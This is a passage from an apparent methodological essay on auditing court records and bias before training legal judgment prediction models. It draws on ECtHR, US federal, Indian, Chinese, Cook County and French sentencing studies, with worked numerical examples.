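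Pasquale and Cashwell also dismiss the study's 79% accuracy. They say that with enough data on the judges' breakfasts and shirt buttons, a researcher could find some combination that did as well. This is true only of the cases used to find the combination, because a chance pattern would fail on new ones. Nationality is more worrying, because if a court treated one group differently, it would probably continue to do so, and the pattern would hold in new cases.

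Defenders can reply that a forecast doesn't have to explain anything. Alexander repeats an example from economics, in which a ruler needs to know what causes rain to decide whether to pay for a rain dance, but only whether it will rain to decide whether to carry an umbrella. A litigant deciding whether to settle likewise needs only the forecast. Pasquale and Cashwell quote a different reply from a Wisconsin official, who defended sentencing algorithms by saying that a judge's head is "a black box, too". They answer that judges must explain important decisions, and that people can question judges and rebuke them for discrimination. Legal realists have long argued that a judge's stated reasons may not be the real ones, but a higher court can at least examine them.

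The umbrella argument works for forecasts, but it doesn't justify calling a prediction legally correct, because legal correctness depends on reasons and a matching outcome doesn't supply them.

### Cases on which judges disagree

Philosophers of law dispute whether every case has a right answer. *Label Indeterminacy in AI & Law* (Steging and Zbiegień, 2025) contrasts Ronald Dworkin, who held that even hard cases have one in principle, with critics who think legal rules often leave the result open. Without settling this dispute, a developer can still ask how often judges who hear the same case disagree.

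The European Court of Human Rights publishes its judges' votes. *Through the Lens of Split Vote* (Xu et al., 2024) collects them for about 11,000 cases, counting each article allegedly violated in a case as a separate decision, for a total of 17,604. The judges split on about 7% of these decisions. In roughly 60% of the split votes by seven-judge chambers, only one judge dissented.

A model trained on the majority results had an F1 of 69.3 on unanimous decisions and 53.7 on split ones. Its difficulty with a split decision was almost unrelated to the closeness of the vote, so it did not capture how divided the judges were. Xu and colleagues then trained a version on the share of judges who voted each way, but this was not enough to make the model predict disagreement. On split decisions, the distance between its probabilities and the actual votes fell only from 41.0 to 40.7 on a scale of 0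 to 100, and its F1 dropped to 46.2.

The judges disagreed slightly more when the accused state had a high democracy rating. In cases about torture or inhuman treatment, they also disagreed more when the applicant was in a vulnerable position. The study lists a p-value of 0.006 for this second finding, but its test statistic of 1.89 would normally give about 0.06, which is not conventionally significant. If the pattern is real, the labels in these cases are less certain for vulnerable applicants, who are among the people an auditor would most want to protect.

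Strasbourg judges' agreement on 93% of decisions is a weaker defense of the labels than it may seem, because the judges discuss each case together before they vote, and another panel might have unanimously reached the opposite decision. When a trial judge sits alone, there is no record of how colleagues would have decided. *The Judge Variable* therefore challenges models that ignore which judge is deciding, although measuring how much judges differ requires comparable cases as well as the judges' names.

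### Reversed decisions and changed laws

The European Court of Human Rights sometimes decides a case twice. Its 17-judge Grand Chamber hears a small number of cases, some of them after a seven-judge chamber has already ruled. The chamber's decision binds the parties unless the Grand Chamber changes it. Steging and Zbiegień treated the Grand Chamber's decisions as correct and asked what 5,902 chamber decisions about fair trials could then stand for, since the Grand Chamber might have decided some of those cases differently.

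Steging and Zbiegień compared nine ways of labeling the chamber cases. The usual one accepts the chamber's result. Others leave the chamber cases out, copy the label of the most similar Grand Chamber case, keep only unanimous decisions, or record a violation if even one judge voted for it. They then trained the same type of model on each set of labels. For one ordinary case, the predicted probability of a violation was 0.02 when only unanimous chamber decisions were kept and 0.93 when a single vote was enough to record a violation. They examined the case and found no clear reason for the difference.

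Some of the spread may arise because counting every single vote for a violation makes violations more common in the training data. The experiment can't show which labels are best, because only 34 Grand Chamber cases were available for testing and scores on them were low and erratic. But it shows that an assumption most researchers leave unstated can reverse a prediction.

Reversals and new laws affect a label differently. When a higher court reverses a decision on a point of law, it declares that the original outcome was wrong from the start. If a parliament instead amends the statute, the old outcome remains right for its time but becomes a poor guide to new cases. Valvoda and colleagues repeat earlier researchers' warning that legal datasets may have no way to record later reversals. *AR-Bench* (2026) tests models on finding errors in judgments that courts have already finalized. It cites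 a 65.8% rise in appeals in China between 2015 and 2024 as one sign of the pressure on judges.

Statutes often change. *NitiBench+* (2026), a study of Thai law, found that most of the court decisions it checked cite law that changed between the decision and September 1, 2026. It also examined 53 legal benchmarks from 19 jurisdictions. Of these, 44 cite statutes in their reference answers, but only ten date every item and nine identify the version of the statute. None grades models on using the right version.

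Developers can date their labels, link appeals to the decisions under appeal, and supply the current statute with each case. Supplying the statute may not be enough. *LawShift* (Han, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested five judgment prediction models on 31 types of statutory change and found that the models adapted poorly. A model that has learned to connect certain facts with a certain sentence may keep doing so after the statute changes.

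### What the lawyers argued

Courts mostly decide the claims that lawyers put to them. Suppose two tenants have the same defense to an eviction, because their landlords gave them too little notice. One has a lawyer who raises the defense, and she wins. The other has no lawyer, never mentions the notice, and loses. Both labels accurately record what the court did. If the court may consider only the arguments it hears, both decisions may have been lawful. In that case, what the law required for the second tenant depends on whether we consider only the arguments she made or the full facts.

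Valvoda and colleagues explain how standard datasets hide this difference. A typical Strasbourg label has a 1 for every article the state violated and a 0 for every other article, so a 0 can mean either that the court rejected a claim or that nobody made one. They propose labelling these cases differently, and report that this improved predictions in their earlier work. They also want datasets to include the lawyers' briefs, because a judgment probably omits some of the precedents the losing side relied on.

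Good lawyers do affect outcomes, so a forecast that ignored them would mislead the client. But a lawyer's name is hard to interpret as an input. Alexander notes that a lawyer may win often because she is good at choosing strong cases. Hiring her because of the model's prediction doesn't make a client's case stronger.

Having a lawyer is also a proxy for wealth. A low predicted chance of winning may be an accurate forecast for the tenant without a lawyer, and a legal aid office could respond by finding her one. But someone who read the same number as a statement of what the law requires might conclude that she has no defense.

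### Which cases get a label

A case gets a label only after many people have made decisions about it. In a criminal case, someone reports the conduct or the police notice it, and a prosecutor decides whether to bring charges and which ones. If the defendant pleads guilty to a lesser offense in a plea bargain, the conviction reflects the bargain more than the conduct. Most civil disputes settle without a judgment, and courts don't publish every judgment they give. *Bias in Legal Data for Generative AI* (Sargeant and Magnusson, 2024) calls for examining case law more critically for reasons like these and surveys the types of bias in it.

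The cases in the Strasbourg study that Pasquale and Cashwell criticize had passed through several of these filters. The court rejects the vast majority of applications at an early stage and does not report them. From the rest, Aletras and colleagues used only judgments in English, about a third of the total, and only those concerning three articles of the convention. They then discarded cases at random until they had equal numbers of violations and non-violations.

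This last step, called balancing, changes what a model's probabilities mean. In Steging and Zbiegień's chamber cases from before 2015, the court found a violation 87.5% of the time, which is odds of 7 to 1. After balancing, the odds in the training data are 1 to 1. To convert a balanced model's answer back to the court's actual rates, one multiplies the odds:

actual odds = balanced odds × (0.875 / 0.125)

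If the balanced model gives a case a 50% chance of a violation, the probability in a court with those rates is therefore 87.5%. Balancing helps a model learn from rare outcomes, but a litigant who saw the unconverted figure would badly underestimate the chance of a violation.

Selection can also hide a disparity. Suppose 100 people in group A and 100 in group B each take goods from a shop and push past a guard on the way out. Prosecutors can charge this as theft or robbery. Courts give 6 months for theft and 24 for robbery, whatever the defendant's group.

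| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Charged with theft (6 months) | 80 | 50 |
| Charged with robbery (24 months) | 20 | 50 |
| Average sentence | 9.6 months | 15.0 months |

An auditor who compares sentences for the same charge finds no gap between the groups. A model that takes the charge as input predicts every sentence perfectly, and its predictions show no gap between the groups within each charge. Yet members of group B receive sentences 5.4 months longer on average for the same conduct.

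The auditor can see the difference in averages, but can't tell from court records alone whether it comes from the prosecutors or from worse conduct by B. The case facts may make B's conduct look worse, since a theft judgment can leave out the push while a robbery judgment has to describe it as force. To find the disparity, the auditor needs police reports or other records from before the charge. If the prosecutors had instead dropped 40 of the cases against A and charged everyone else with theft, the average sentence would be 6 months in both groups, and the auditor would not see even a difference in averages.

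If a judge refuses bail, nobody can find out whether the defendant would have come back for trial. Steging and Zbiegień call this label indeterminacy, and distinguish it from selection bias, where the case itself is missing from the data. Suppose a court releases 60 of 100 defendants and 12 of those 60 fail to appear, a rate of 20%. If it had released all 100, between 12 and 52 could have failed to appear, depending on the other 40.

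Any single figure in that range depends on an assumption that nobody can verify. Using the 20% rate for everyone assumes that the detained defendants were no riskier than the others. Counting all 40 as people who would have fled assumes that the judge never detained anyone unnecessarily, and a model trained on those labels learns to repeat the judge's decisions. The Hindi bail collection described earlier avoids this problem because its label is the judge's decision, which exists for every case, but only as long as nobody reads "bail refused" as "likely to flee".

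### When predictions change the later record

A prediction about a lawsuit can determine whether a court ever hears it. Alexander worries about this even for tools that work perfectly. If lawyers accept only claims that resemble past winners, courts hear fewer new arguments, and the next model is trained on a narrower set of cases. She borrows Lauren Edelman's term "endogenous" to describe law whose inputs become the same as its outputs.

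Her example is *Elisa B. v. Superior Court*, which the California Supreme Court decided in 2005. Emily B. sought child support from her former partner, Elisa, for twins Emily had conceived during the relationship. The statute referred to a mother and a father, and California's courts had not faced the question before. The court ruled for Emily by analogy with earlier cases, including one about a woman who had raised her half-brother as her son.

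Alexander doubts that a prediction tool would have rated Emily's chances highly, so a lawyer who relied on one might have turned her away. She bases this partly on the weak analogical reasoning of the models of the time, but today's language models are far better at it. Even so, a model trained to match past outcomes would have had no earlier success like Emily's to learn from.

Suppose lawyers see 100 discrimination claims, of which 30 would succeed in court. A model gives 60 of them low scores and the lawyers decline those, although 10 would have won. The other 40 go to court and 20 succeed. The next dataset includes only those 40, so its success rate is 50% instead of 30%. Nobody can use it to discover that the model was wrong about 10 of the declined claims, just as nobody can discover what the detained defendants would have done if released.

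Feedback can also entrench a bias that the model has measured accurately. Pasquale and Cashwell point out that if courts are biased against a class of good claims, an accurate tool will lead lawyers to stop bringing them. If judges consulted the predictions as well, later labels would partly reflect the model's earlier predictions.

How much of this happens is unknown. In research from 2014 and 2015, before prediction tools were widely available, Alexander and two colleagues found that employment lawyers were already moving from discrimination claims to wage claims, which are easier to prove. Some people with good discrimination claims could not find a lawyer. Prediction tools could entrench this preference for wage claims. They could also weaken it, if lawyers used reliable predictions to fill most of their caseload with safe cases, which would let them take some risky ones. Alexander considers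 the net effect an open empirical question.

She suggests protecting unusual claims by training models on extra examples of novel arguments that succeeded. This would raise the scores of such claims but distort the probabilities in the same way as balancing. A legal aid office could instead accept a small random share of the claims that its model scores low. It could then compare the real outcomes with the low predictions, and later models could learn from those outcomes.

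## Measuring disparities in the past judgments

Once a developer has decided what the labels mean, the next step is to measure how the labels differ between groups. This audit should come before training because it shows which disparities a model could learn and gives later tests a baseline. For example, if courts gave one group terms a month longer than another's and the model predicts terms three months longer for that group, the model has widened the gap.

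### Comparing similar cases

Suppose courts sentenced 100 people from group A and 100 from group B for theft.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Small thefts | 80 people, 4 months each | 50 people, 5 months each |
| Large thefts | 20 people, 14 months each | 50 people, 15 months each |
| Average sentence | 6 months | 10 months |

The raw gap is 4 months, but for thefts of the same size, B's sentences are only 1 month longer. The other 3 months are there because more of B's thefts were large, which is a legal reason for a longer sentence.

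With many legal factors, an auditor usually makes this comparison with a regression:

sentence = *a* + *b* × group + *c*₁ × factor₁ + *c*₂ × factor₂ + …

Here "group" is 0 for A and 1 for B, and the factors are facts such as the sum stolen or a confession. The adjusted gap, *b*, is the average difference between people with the same recorded factors, so it depends on which factors are included. If the data did not include the sums stolen, *b* would be 4 months, and the auditor would blame the courts for 3 months that the law explains. But adding factors does not always improve the estimate, because unequal treatment may already have shaped some of them.

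### Adjustments that hide a disparity

Criminal history is an example. Suppose 100 people in group A and 100 in group B have each stolen once before. Police patrol B's neighborhoods more heavily, so 60 people in B have a conviction for that earlier theft, compared with 20 in A. All 200 now commit the same new theft, and courts give 6 months to people without a record and 10 months to people with one. Sentences average 6.8 months in A and 8.4 in B. After the auditor adjusts for criminal record, the gap is zero.

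The adjusted figure shows that judges treated people with the same criminal record alike, and the law generally allows judges to consider that record. But people who behaved identically still received sentences 1.6 months apart, as the raw figure shows. A model that takes the criminal record as input will reproduce that difference.

Adjusting for the charge can hide prosecutors' choices, as in the earlier example of a push that counted as theft for some people and robbery for others. FWD.us, an American advocacy group, cites research showing that federal prosecutors are 65% more likely to charge Black men than similarly situated white men with offenses that carry a mandatory minimum sentence.

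The way a judgment describes the facts can also hide a disparity. If a judge writes that one defendant "shoved" a guard and another "brushed past" him, software that extracts facts from the text may record violence only in the first case. An auditor who then adjusts for violence treats the judge's choice of words as a legal difference between the cases.

| Adjustment | What the remaining gap measures | What the adjustment can hide |
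|---|---|---|
| Conduct, from police or victim reports | Different sentences for the same reported conduct | Unequal reporting or police work |
| Charge | Different sentences for the same charge | Unequal charging and plea bargains |
| Criminal record | Different sentences for the same record | Unequal policing and earlier convictions |
| Facts in the judgment | Different sentences for the same description | Unequal descriptions by judges |
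| Court or district | Different sentences in the same court | Harsher courts where one group mostly lives |

An auditor can report the gap without adjustments and then after each adjustment. If the gap disappears after adjusting for the charge, the auditor should examine the prosecutors' records next.

### Race and sex in US federal courts

The latest official study of American federal sentences also shows how much the choice of which outcome to measure matters. The U.S. Sentencing Commission (2023) compared sentences from fiscal years 2017 to 2021, adjusting for the personal and offense characteristics it had data on.

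| Comparison | All sentences | Likelihood of probation | Prison terms only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black men with White men | 13.4% longer | 23.4% lower | 4.7% longer |
| Hispanic men with White men | 11.2% longer | 26.6% lower | 1.9% longer |
| Hispanic women with White women | 27.8% longer | 29.7% lower | 5.9% shorter |
| Women with men | 29.2% shorter | 39.6% higher | 11.3% shorter |

Most of the difference came from the decision whether to imprison someone. Black women were also 11.2% less likely than White women to get probation, but the length of their prison terms did not differ significantly. Among men who went to prison, the racial gap was largest for short terms. Black men's terms were 6.8% longer than White men's among sentences of up to 18 months, 1.3% longer between 18 and 60 months, and about 1% shorter above 60 months.

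A developer who trains only on prison terms therefore leaves out the decision with the largest gap. The remaining terms can even make the group that judges treat more harshly look favored. Suppose groups A and B each have 50 serious cases and 50 minor ones, and every serious case gets 24 months. Judges give probation in all of A's minor cases but imprison 25 of B's minor offenders for 6 months. The average prison term is then 24 months for A and 18 for B, although no member of B received a lighter sentence than a member of A in a similar case. This could explain why Hispanic women had shorter prison terms but a much lower chance of probation. However, the Commission adjusted for the offense, so the explanation works only if its data missed some differences in seriousness.

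The percentages for all sentences are also hard to interpret, because 94% of the people in the study went to prison. If 6% of White men got probation and the rate for Black men was 23.4% lower, only 1.4 more Black men in 100 would go to prison. With prison terms also 4.7% longer, their average sentence would be about 6% higher, well below the reported 13.4%. White men's probation rate may have been higher than 6%, but the 13.4% figure probably also reflects how the statistical model treats a sentence of zero months. The probation and prison figures are easier to interpret separately.

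The study covered more than 300,000 people, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the main differences. Missing information is a more serious concern. Carlton Reeves, chair of the U.S. Sentencing Commission, said in its news release that data on decisions by police and prosecutors was unavailable. The study could be missing legal differences that nobody recorded, as well as disparities that arose before sentencing.

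### Judges assigned by rule in India

When courts assign cases to judges regardless of who the defendant is, an auditor can measure some kinds of bias without a full list of legal factors. *In-Group Bias in the Indian Judiciary* (Ash, Asher and colleagues, 2023) used this method on criminal cases from 2010 to 2018. In India's lower courts, the police station and the charge determine the courtroom, and judges rotate between courtrooms. Two similar defendants in the same court may therefore get different judges almost at random.

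Ash and colleagues asked whether judges favor defendants of their own sex or religion. For sex, they estimated:

acquittal = β₁ × male judge + β₂ × male defendant + β₃ × (male judge × male defendant) + controls

The controls limit the comparison to defendants who faced the same type of charge in the same court and month. β₁ is the effect of a male judge on a woman's chance of acquittal, and β₁ + β₃ is the effect on a man's. β₃ is the difference between these two effects and measures whether defendants do better before a judge of their own sex.

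Male judges acquitted women 0.8 percentage points less often than female judges did, and men 0.6 points less often. The estimate of own-sex favoritism was 0.1 points after rounding, and the sample of 5.3 million cases ruled out an effect above 0.6 points with 95% confidence. The estimate of own-religion favoritism, based on 5.7 million cases, was also close to zero, with the same upper limit. Similar studies in other countries have usually found effects of 5 to 20 points, although Ash and colleagues found signs that studies with null results often go unpublished.

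This is strong evidence against favoritism toward one's own group, but it isn't evidence that Indian courts treat every group equally. Suppose every judge, Muslim or not, acquits 15% of Muslim defendants and 20% of other defendants whose cases are equally strong. Then β₃ is zero because judges don't favor their own group, but the acquittal rates still differ by 5 percentage points. Ash and colleagues say that their results do not rule out this kind of general bias, or bias in arrests and charges. A model trained on these records could learn either kind of bias.

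The result may also differ in special circumstances. The 2023 version found that sharing a judge's religion raised the chance of acquittal by about 2 percentage points during Ramadan, but the evidence was weak (p = 0.09). The summary of the 2025 journal version by Ash and colleagues reports zero effects even where identity may be especially salient, but some favoritism when judge and defendant share a rare surname, which the study uses as a rough sign of shared caste.

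The court records did not give anyone's sex or religion, so Ash and colleagues trained a neural network to infer both from names. It was 97% accurate on a hand-checked sample. Developers with similar records could do the same, but even small error rates matter when one group is small. For example, if 14% of defendants are Muslim and a classifier labels 98% of each group correctly, about 11% of the people it labels Muslim are not Muslim, and a true 10-point gap between the groups appears as a gap of about 8.8 points.

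### Virtual judges in China

Many datasets contain the text of judgments but no columns for facts such as the sum stolen or the injury caused, so researchers have tried using prediction models to hold the facts constant. *Equality before the Law* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) examines whether Chinese courts in different regions would give the same case different prison terms. Ideally, judges from each region would decide the same cases independently. Wang and colleagues replaced them with "virtual judges", each a model trained only on one region's cases.

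The method produces a score called the Legal Inconsistency Coefficient:

1. Split the cases into *K* groups, such as seven regions, and keep the same number from each.
2. Train one model per group to predict the prison term from the facts.
3. Have every model predict a term for every test case.
4. Standardize each prediction by subtracting the average recorded term and dividing by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the terms vary.
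5. Calculate the disagreement on each case, and average it over all test cases.

With F₁ to F_K as the standardized predictions for a case and F̄ as their average, the disagreement is

S = √{ [(F₁ − F̄)² + … + (F_K − F̄)²] / K }

Suppose the average term is 12 months, the standard deviation is 10 months, and three virtual judges predict 14, 17 and 20 months. Their standardized predictions are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, with an average of 0.5. The squared distances from the average are 0.09, 0 and 0.09, so S = √(0.18 / 3) = 0.245. Multiplying S by the standard deviation gives about 2.5 months.

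Wang and colleagues checked the method on artificial data. They copied the same set of cases for each group, then multiplied the sentences by different amounts, using a factor β to set the size of the differences. With two groups and β = 0.1, one group's sentences fell by about 10% on average and the other's rose by about 10%. The coefficient increased with β, with a correlation of at least 0.94.

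But the coefficient was well above zero even when the groups had identical facts and sentences, because separately trained neural networks disagree somewhat anyway. For theft, it was 0.200 with two groups and 0.325 with seven. With seven groups, it stayed at 0.325 at β = 0.1 and rose only to 0.334 at β = 0.2. The high correlation therefore comes mostly from large differences, and the method can barely detect small ones.

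The formula makes the measured disagreement depend on the number of groups. If predictions differ only by random noise, the average disagreement among seven predictions is about 1.6 times that between two. Coefficients for seven regions and two sexes are therefore not directly comparable.

The next table shows results for real cases from CAIL2018. For the fourth column, Wang and colleagues randomly split one region's cases into seven groups for the crimes with enough data.

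| Crime | Terms under 3 years | Seven regions | Seven random groups, one region | Men and women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 55% | 0.457 | 0.371 | 0.216 |
| Drug trafficking | 67% | 0.487 | 0.304 | 0.182 |
| Drug possession | 73% | 0.541 | – | 0.258 |
| Intentional injury | 84% | 0.274 | – | 0.163 |
| Traffic offense | 86% | 0.553 | 0.127 | 0.251 |
| Theft | 95% | 0.376 | 0.262 | 0.220 |
| Picking quarrels and provoking trouble | 97% | 0.698 | 0.145 | 0.351 |
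| Disrupting public service | 100% | 0.725 | – | 0.353 |
| Providing venues for drug users | 100% | 0.870 | – | 0.338 |

The comparison with random groups is the best evidence of regional differences, since both columns use seven groups of the same size. The regional coefficient is higher than the random one for all five crimes. The difference is large for picking quarrels, a vaguely defined public order offense, and small for fraud. Wang and colleagues also found that regional inconsistency barely changed between 2013–2015 and 2016–2018.

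Some of the measured disparity may be lawful. Wang and colleagues treat any regional difference as inconsistency because China has one national criminal law. But in Deng's fraud case, the threshold for a "huge" amount depended on the province, so virtual judges from two provinces could reach different judgments on the same fraud and both be correct. Groups may also have different kinds of cases, and a model can give odd predictions for cases unlike those it was trained on.

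The evidence of inconsistency by sex is weaker. The coefficient for theft was 0.220, compared with 0.200 for identical sentences, and the coefficient for intentional injury was 0.163, compared with 0.153. Both differences are smaller than the variation between repeated runs of the simulation. Wang and colleagues conclude that inconsistency is much smaller by sex than by region. This is probably right, but part of the difference between the scores arises because there are only two sexes in the comparison and seven regions.

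They also conclude that courts sentence serious crimes more consistently than minor ones. The standardization alone could produce some of this pattern. A disagreement of two months counts as 0.1 if the standard deviation is 20 months but as 0.4 if it is 5, so crimes with a narrow range of sentences can get high scores for small differences. Sample size may also contribute, since the two crimes with the highest regional scores had 500 cases per region and the two with the lowest had 5,000. But it can't explain the whole pattern, because disrupting public service and providing venues for drug users also had high scores for sex, with 5,000 cases per group.

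Wang and colleagues did not measure differences by ethnicity or household registration (*hukou*), the status that ties people to a rural or urban home district. The regional results can't show these differences either, because a rural migrant sentenced in a city falls in the same group as the city's registered residents.

### Reducing the coefficient without changing the sentences

Wang and colleagues then used the coefficient to test two methods of reducing regional bias in models. In both, the seven models share an encoder, the part of a network that turns text into numbers, but each learns separately how to convert those numbers into a prison term. The shared method trains the encoder on all regions together. The adversarial method also trains it to prevent a second network from predicting which region a case came from. The table shows the results for theft, with each coefficient followed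 by the average error in months.

| Network | Separate models | Shared encoder | Adversarial encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| DGN | 0.376; 6.74 | 0.056; 5.18 | 0.128; 7.40 |
| DPCNN | 0.307; 6.22 | 0.191; 7.95 | 0.175; 8.30 |
| GRU | 0.298; 6.27 | 0.084; 5.05 | 0.117; 6.80 |
| BERT | 0.305; 5.48 | 0.194; 5.01 | 0.175; 7.76 |

The shared encoder reduced the coefficient for every network and the error for three of the four. The adversarial encoder increased the error every time, as one would expect if regional information helps predict what courts decided. For intentional injury, it raised BERT's error from 8.08 to 12.53 months. Wang and colleagues therefore favor methods like the shared encoder, which balance consistency and accuracy.

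However, the court record was the same in every column. For DGN, the network that Wang and colleagues used for their main results, the coefficient fell by 85% because the researchers trained the models differently. An auditor can compare coefficients only if the training method stays the same. A low coefficient also doesn't prove that a model is fair. If every region punished migrants too harshly, all seven virtual judges could give identical predictions and still reproduce the unwarranted disparity.

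### "Typical" and "fair" judges in Cook County

In *Identifying biases in legal data*, Sargent and Weber (2021) compared a "typical" judge with a "fair" one. The typical judge is a model trained on past decisions in Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago. The fair judge is the same kind of model, trained under a constraint that limits differences between groups. For narcotics and theft cases, Sargent and Weber predicted whether a defendant got a reduced charge and whether the court released the defendant without requiring payment (a free bond).

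In the record, 48% of Black men and 51% of White men received a reduced charge, as did 49% of Black women and 52% of White women. Free bonds went to 62% of Black men and 64% of White men, and to 49% of Black women and 53% of White women. None of these figures adjusts for differences between cases.

The next table shows, in percentage points, the gap between groups in how often the typical judge predicted the favorable decision. Sargent and Weber used two algorithms, logistic regression and boosted decision trees. They also trained each on balanced data, with equal numbers of both outcomes.

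| Decision | Regression | Regression, balanced | Trees | Trees, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reduced charge, narcotics | 6.8 | 1.9 | 9.7 | 3.5 |
| Reduced charge, theft | 12.1 | 4.1 | 14.1 | 6.4 |
| Free bond, narcotics | 6.2 | 3.6 | 7.6 | 7.4 |
| Free bond, theft | 10.3 | 2.7 | 2.6 | 5.1 |

Constraining the regression model to give both groups the same rate reduced the gap for free bonds in theft cases from 10.3 points to 0.4. With trees, the gap fell only from 2.6 to 2.3. Sargent and Weber conclude that comparing typical and fair judges measures the bias in the data.

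The table gives reason to doubt this. For free bonds in theft cases, the two algorithms learned from the same decisions, yet one produced a gap four times as large as the other's. The effect of balancing the outcomes is even stronger evidence, because a measure of the courts' behavior should not change much after a small change to the data. About 51% of theft defendants had obtained a reduced charge, so balancing removed less than 2% of cases, yet the regression's gap fell from 12.1 points to 4.1.

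Sargent and Weber attribute part of the bias to the large number of Black men in the data, because balancing usually reduced the gaps. But they balanced the outcomes, not the groups, so the experiment can't support that explanation. The reported gaps also don't separate race from sex. This matters for bonds, where the recorded outcomes differ by 11 to 13 points between men and women of the same race and by 2 to 4 points between races.

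The models' seven inputs included the charge, the defendant's age, the judge and the arresting agency, but not criminal history, so some of the gap could have a legal explanation. Sargent and Weber did not test how accurately either model matched real decisions, so it is unclear how well their "typical judge" represents real judges. The method may still help a developer see how a constraint affects a particular model. The original rates and a regression with the right legal factors are more reliable for measuring disparities in the record.

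### One model per judge in France

Virtual judges can also represent individual judges. *The Judge Variable* tested whether models trained on one French judge's past decisions predict that judge's rulings better than a general model does. It used 18,937 appeal court rulings on whether a child should live with the mother, the father or both. France makes it a crime to reuse judges' names to evaluate or predict their professional practices, so the study replaced the names with pseudonyms.

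Thirteen presiding judges had more than 300 rulings each. The study trained a separate model on each judge's rulings and a general model on 11,975 rulings by other judges, using three algorithms and two ways of balancing the training data. The best judge-specific model, for a judge called Orillon, had a macro-F1 of 92.85%, compared with 82.63% for the best version of the general model.

These two figures come from different algorithms and different test cases. The difference in class balance is too small to explain the gap. Orillon sent 65% of children to live with their mother, 23% with their father and 12% with both, compared with 68%, 22% and 10% for the general group. A model that always predicted "mother" would have a macro-F1 of about 26% on Orillon's cases and 27% on the general group's, so Orillon's cases were not easier by this measure.

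Small samples are a much better explanation. Orillon's model got 60 of only 63 test rulings right. A 95% confidence interval for that accuracy runs from about 87% to 98%, which includes the general model's 87.5%. When the study balanced the training data differently, Orillon's model got 57 right, and those three extra errors lowered its macro-F1 from 92.85% to 86.54%. The 92.85% is also the highest of 78 judge-specific results (13 judges, three algorithms and two runs), and the highest of many noisy scores is usually partly luck.

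A fairer comparison tests both kinds of model on the same judge's cases with the same algorithm. The study did this for the second run:

| Algorithm | Judges for whom the specific model won | Average advantage, macro-F1 points |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 13 of 13 | 5.3 |
| XGBoost | 9 of 13 | About 3 |
| Support vector classifier | 9 of 13 | 5.8 |

The judge-specific models still do better overall, so luck with one judge can't explain the whole result. But their advantage is at most about half the headline gap, and for Orillon's cases the general support vector classifier scored higher than the judge-specific one, 88.59% to 86.54%.

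Siblings may account for some of what remains. The dataset has a separate ruling for each child, and Orillon's 311 rulings came from 154 cases. Siblings' rulings usually involve the same parents and dispute, and often have the same outcome. *The Judge Variable* doesn't say that it kept siblings together when it split the data. If it didn't, a judge-specific model could have been trained on one child's ruling and tested on a sibling's, while the general model was trained on neither. This would favor the judge-specific model even if all judges decided alike.

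The models may also have learned patterns specific to a court or period rather than to a judge. Orillon sat in Lyon from 2008 to 2012, so a model trained on Orillon's rulings is trained only on rulings from Lyon in those years. Unlike in India, the design does not ensure that each judge's cases are comparable with those of colleagues. A stronger test would keep siblings together and compare each judge with invented judges, made by randomly grouping rulings by other judges from the same court and years. If models of real judges improve on the general model more than models of invented judges do, that would be better evidence that the person deciding the case matters.

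## Finding out which features the model relies on

An audit of the court record shows which disparities a model could learn, but not which ones a particular model has learned. Two models with the same accuracy can base their predictions on different parts of a case description. Developers therefore need other tests to find out whether a model relies on a sensitive attribute or a proxy for one, even if they have deleted the attribute from the input.

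### Why deleting the attribute is not enough

In the earlier example, courts sentenced groups A and B to 12 and 15 months on the same facts, and the district name preserved part of that gap in the model's predictions after a developer deleted group membership. Suppose 80% of A live in a northern district, where the model predicts 12.6 months, and 80% of B live in a southern one, where it predicts 14.4. The average gap between the groups is then 1.08 months, or 36% of the original three. The deletion also raises the predicted sentence for members of A who live in the south from 12 months to 14.4.

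If a share *s* of each group lives in its own district, the model preserves (2*s* − 1)² of the gap, or 64% when *s* is 90%. Several weak clues can have the same effect as one strong one. Suppose the district, the court's name and the defendant's occupation each match the group 80% of the time and are independent within each group. A model that uses two of these clues preserves 53% of the gap, and one that uses all three preserves 66%.

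Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, proposes a way to find proxies in lending data. For each value of a feature, one compares the odds that a person with that value belongs to the group with the odds in the whole population:

strength of evidence = odds among people with the value / odds overall

In the southern district, the odds of belonging to B are 4 to 1, compared with 1 to 1 overall, so the strength is 4. For a group that makes up 3% of the population, a district would provide equally strong evidence if only 11% of its residents belonged to the group. A developer who instead looked for values where 95% of people belong to the group would require a strength of 19 for group B and about 614 for the smaller group, and would miss most proxies for the smaller group.

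The test uses a feature's most revealing value, not its average, because a rare value can identify some people even when the feature reveals little about everyone else. The name of a particular mosque in a court judgment could do this. But the test examines one feature at a time, so it can miss features that reveal the group only in combination. It also doesn't establish which proxies are acceptable. Sharma notes that lenders may use credit scores even though these differ between demographic groups.

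Prosecutors face a similar choice under California's race-blind charging rules, which require them to review crime reports with racial information removed. *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit* (2026) evaluated software that does this and recommended that regulators consider also removing locations and physical descriptions beyond skin tone. Removing locations would cause a problem in sentencing, because Deng's province set the legal threshold for a "huge" fraud, and a model without the province could not apply the law correctly. A developer could replace the province with the threshold, which keeps the legal information and removes most of what the place name reveals.

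### A word that predicted the outcome

*Deconfounding Legal Judgment Prediction for European Court of Human Rights Cases* (Santosh, Xu and colleagues, 2022) was an early demonstration that models rely on legally irrelevant text. It used the Strasbourg dataset that Chalkidis and colleagues published in 2019, and showed that cases with the two outcomes differed in ways unrelated to human rights. The table describes the training cases.

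| | Violation | Non-violation |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 3,551 | 3,549 |
| Inadmissible cases | 0 | 2,608 |
| Contain the word "represented" | 17% | 68% |
| Average number of the first paragraph | 6.1 | 1.8 |
| Average length in sentences | 55 | 35 |

Most of these differences come from the inadmissible cases. The court declares an application inadmissible if, for example, the applicant missed the deadline or had not first gone through the domestic courts. The court never examines whether the state violated the convention in these cases, but the dataset labels them as non-violations.

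Almost all inadmissible cases begin their facts section with a standard sentence giving the applicant's name, nationality and legal representative. In admissible cases, this information is in a separate section on procedure, which the dataset leaves out. The procedure section also uses up the first few paragraph numbers, so the facts start at a higher number. A rule that predicts "no violation" whenever the word "represented" appears would be right in about three quarters of the training cases. (The study's text at one point links the word to violations, but its own counts show the opposite.)

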